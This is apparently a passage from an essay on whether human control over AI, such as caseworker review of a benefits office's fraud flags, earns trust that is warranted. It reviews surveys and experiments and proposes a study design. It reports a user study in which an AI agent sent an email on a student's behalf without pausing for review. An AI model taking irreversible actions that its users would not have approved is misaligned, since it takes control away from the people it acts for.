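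In a special Eurobarometer survey carried out across the EU in spring 2024, about 62% of respondents viewed robots and AI at work positively, and 84% thought AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. These answers could reflect a demand for human control or for strict data protection law.

### What people do

People's use of AI often doesn't match the opinions they give pollsters. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, although the wording of the question had changed. One in five used them to get medical advice. But SSRS (2026) reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life in June 2026, compared with 37% in 2021.

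In the survey by Kennedy and colleagues, 61% of respondents wanted more control and 73% would let AI help them with daily tasks at least a little. Those shares add up to 134%, so at least 34% gave both answers. The two answers are consistent, because someone can want help and also want to be able to refuse it.

People seem to want somebody to check AI's output, but often don't check it when they are responsible for doing so at work. Two in three employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said AI had led them to make mistakes in their work. A claimant who is reassured that a caseworker checks the software might be less so if she remembered accepting AI output unchecked in her own job.

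Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of trust. O'Neill noted in 2002 that people who said they distrusted many kinds of institutions still drank tap water and took medicines. Some of this behaviour reflects trust that people don't admit to pollsters, and some reflects a lack of choice. Half of the employees in the Melbourne survey felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI. The claimant has even less choice because only one office pays her benefits, so filling in its forms is no evidence that she trusts it.

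Public trust in human control may also depend on which humans have it. In the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults, found similar doubts about companies managing AI by themselves, and a wider call for government restrictions. Many Americans therefore want the government to keep AI under control but doubt that it can. People who distrust the benefits office for reasons unrelated to software may not be reassured to hear that its staff make the final decision.

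### Letting people adjust a forecast

To find out whether control causes trust, researchers have to vary how much control people have. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey did this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Their earlier experiments had shown that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they have also seen it do better than a human forecaster.

In the first of the 2018 experiments, participants predicted how well students had done on a standardised test. They could earn more by being accurate, and chose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. When they had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, only about a third chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points, about three-quarters chose it. Participants who could make adjustments also predicted more accurately, because more of them used the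 model.

This is the best evidence for the causal claim, since participants had money at stake and the researchers controlled who could change what. A second experiment complicates that claim, because people remained almost as willing to use the model when the researchers cut the permitted adjustment from ten points to five or two. They wanted some control but hardly cared how much, even though a two-point adjustment could barely change a forecast.

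This is good news for a manager who wants staff to use accurate software. But the same token adjustment might also win acceptance for a bad model, which is worrying for anyone who hopes that control will help people tell good systems from bad ones. The participants also controlled the forecasts themselves, as a caseworker would, while a claimant has to rely on control that somebody else exercises.

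### What users of AI agents want to approve

Wheeler and colleagues, who asked Americans how much of various tasks they would delegate, also measured trust on a five-point scale. People trusted an AI agent working alone least, at 3.02 on average. Pairing the AI with a human raised trust to 3.43, about the same as for a human worker alone (3.41).

For each extra point of trust in the agent, people wanted about half a point more automation on a similar scale. That fits the second step, though a survey can't show which causes which. Wanting to work with the AI was not independently linked to how much of the task people wanted to delegate. Many apparently wanted the AI to do most of the work but still wanted to be involved. They may also be easier to persuade than the general public, since 62% had a positive attitude to AI.

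All of their answers were about imagined agents. *Assistant or Actor?* watched 20 computer science undergraduates use a real one, OpenClaw, which can read files, run commands and send messages. Each student gave it five tasks and rated it after each:

- finding a payment deadline in a folder;
- writing and sending an email to a professor;
- comparing internship offers;
- planning a two-day schedule;
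- checking which version of an assignment to submit.

Students trusted the agent least with the email to a professor (3.10 out of 5, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks). This was also the task where they most wanted it to ask before acting (4.65, compared with at most 2.85 for the others). The researchers had classed the assignment check as the task with the highest stakes, but students were content to let the agent do it without asking. The agent only told them which file to submit, and they could check that themselves, whereas they could not take back an email once the professor had received it.

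All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the email without asking, even though sending it was part of the task. One admitted telling it to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review first. The paper calls this "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent did something the user would not have authorised, even if the agent did it well. The students had agreed to the task as a whole but wanted to be asked again before the one step they couldn't undo.

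The finding is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Every student did the tasks in the same order, and this version of the agent was built to act without showing a preview. The researchers inferred regret from written comments because no rating measured it directly. The email also scored 3.70 for success, while every other task scored at least 4.30, so some of the distrust may have been an ordinary reaction to a mediocre email.

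Even so, the study is a reason not to rely on what people say in advance. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people wanted AI to do the entire task most often in communication. The students might have said the same before they saw a message sent in their name.

### Judging decisions that somebody else makes

Several experiments have tested how people judge decisions from the outside, as benefits claimants do. In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee had people read about a workplace decision made by either a manager or an algorithm. They thought the two equally fair and trustworthy when the decision was about assigning tasks or scheduling shifts, but they thought the algorithm less fair and trusted it less when it was about hiring or evaluating staff. A fraud ruling is more like an evaluation than a shift rota, so the benefits office should expect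 claimants to trust an algorithm's ruling less than a person's and think it less fair.

Putting people in charge can close much of the gap in perceived legitimacy between automated and human decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Starke and Lünich had 572 people judge EU decisions made by politicians, by AI, or by both together. Respondents tended to see decisions by AI alone as the least legitimate. They rated joint decisions about as highly as those by politicians alone for process and results, but lower for how much say they gave citizens.

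In both experiments, people read short descriptions of decisions that didn't affect them. They couldn't see whether the manager had read the application or the politicians had questioned the AI's advice, so the results show how people respond to being told that a human decides.

### Reviewers in name only

If describing human oversight is enough to win trust, an organisation can gain that trust without providing the oversight. *Governing Algorithmic Decisions* (Waldman and Martin, 2022) gives direct reason to worry about this. People in the study rated short accounts of public decisions that varied in their importance, who oversaw the algorithm and what errors resulted. Human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate even when those decisions were likely to lead to significant errors.

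If the benefits office promises in its letters that a caseworker reviews every flagged claim, claimants cannot find out how long she spends on each one. Green warns that oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable to the courts and agencies that approve it, and claimants can make the same mistake.

A nominal human review can do harm even if it changes no decisions, because it can falsely reassure people. Suppose 100 honest people lose their payments each month, and everyone who appeals gets the money back. If the letter says that software made the decision, 50 of them appeal. If it says that a caseworker confirmed the decision, only 30 do, because the other 20 assume that someone has already checked it. The nominal review then leaves those 20 people without their money. These numbers are invented, and a human name on the letter might instead encourage people to ring and argue. An office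 that tells people a caseworker confirmed the decision should find out which effect this has.

One defence of the nominal reviewer is that reassurance has value in itself, since most people whose claims the office handles will never lose a payment and needn't worry about it. This is true of people whom the office treats correctly, but nominal review harms those the office wrongs. A better defence is that a written promise of review lets a journalist or tribunal ask how long the review takes. If one does, the embarrassment may turn a nominal review into a real one.

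### Other reasons to trust an office

A published error rate is more informative than a promise of human review, which describes what the office does but not how well it works. If the office reports that it wrongly stopped 400 people's payments last year, claimants and their advisers can compare this with the year before. But the office has to publish the right figure. It will be tempted to report that its software classifies 98% of claims correctly, even though such software can still be wrong about half of the claims it flags.

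Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that people trusted a model more when told it was more accurate, but that the stated figure mattered less once they had seen how the model performed. A claimant usually sees only one decision, which isn't enough to tell her whether the stated figure is misleading.

An appeal lets the claimant test the office for herself. If she sends in the undertaker's invoice and gets her payments back within a week, she learns from experience that the office can correct a mistake. But an appeal, like a review, can be a mere formality. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, students worked towards a target that somebody else set. Students who could give their opinion before the target was fixed rated the procedure fairest, those who could give it only afterwards rated it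 less fair, and those who had no say rated it least fair. Being heard made the procedure seem fairer even when it could not change the target. Besides knowing that they may appeal, claimants therefore need to know how often appeals succeed and how long they take.

Compensation is harder to fake, because an office that must pay for every wrongful stop loses money when it is careless. Claimants can see that without understanding the software. But compensation doesn't reach people who never discover the mistake or who have given up on the office, because they don't claim it.

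An independent auditor can find errors that no single claimant could, such as a rule that misreads every payment from a relative. Most claimants can't judge an audit any better than they can judge the software, so they have to trust the auditor. That is easier if the auditor doesn't depend on the office for its next contract. O'Neill was wary of relying on audit and disclosure alone. She thought that crude targets could distort professional work, and that publishing information doesn't help people who can't assess it.

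In an earlier survey of 17 countries, published in 2023 by the University of Queensland and KPMG Australia, about three in four people said they would be more willing to trust AI systems with safeguards such as accuracy monitoring, independent ethics reviews and certification. This is again a stated preference, and people who favour certification may not check what it covers.

Human review alone is the weakest of these reasons for trust, because claimants learn nothing about its quality and the office faces no penalty for doing it badly. People still have to hear appeals and investigate the sample of claims needed for a reliable error rate. Review would be a much better reason for trust if the office published how many flags its caseworkers overturned and how many of those overrides later proved right.

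### What a study would have to measure

To show that human control produces warranted trust, researchers would need to measure both trust and the quality of decisions in the same setting. Surveys measure only attitudes, and experiments on oversight mostly measure only performance. Researchers would also need to separate the effect of what an office does from the effect of what it tells people.

The benefits office could do this without lying to anyone. Suppose caseworkers currently spend one minute on each flagged claim, and the office pays for thirty-minute reviews of a random half. It then sends claimants one of two true letters, again at random. The short letter says only that a caseworker has reviewed the claim. The detailed letter also gives the time spent and the share of payments wrongly stopped after reviews of that length in an earlier trial. The results might look like this (all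 figures are invented):

| Review | Honest people wrongly stopped, per 1,000 flags | Trust the office after the short letter | Trust the office after the detailed letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 100 | 60% | 35% |
| Thirty minutes | 40 | 60% | 70% |

With the short letter, trust is the same whether the office wrongs 100 people or 40, so it doesn't reflect the quality of the review. Trust is 35 percentage points higher where the review is better if people get the detailed letter, and only this result would support the promise. If the office looked only at the short letters, it would see 60% trust and might conclude that one-minute reviews were good enough.

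The study would need a third group in which the money for careful review is spent on something else, such as faster appeals and an outside audit. Without that group, it could show that careful review earns trust, but not that it earns more trust than the alternatives would for the same cost.

Besides asking people whether they trust the office, researchers should record whether claimants whose payments were wrongly stopped appeal, whether they report changes in their income, and whether people who are entitled to benefits stop applying. They should count wrongful stops by investigating a random sample of cases, including ones nobody appealed, because trusting claimants may be the least likely to complain. The participants have to be claimants, including some who have lost money through a mistake, because a volunteer who only reads about a stopped payment loses no money.

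The study should also run long enough to include a public failure. If newspapers reported that the software had misread hundreds of funeral payments, trust ought to fall at first in both groups. It should then recover where the office could prove that caseworkers had caught most of the errors, and stay low where caseworkers had approved them after spending a minute on each case.
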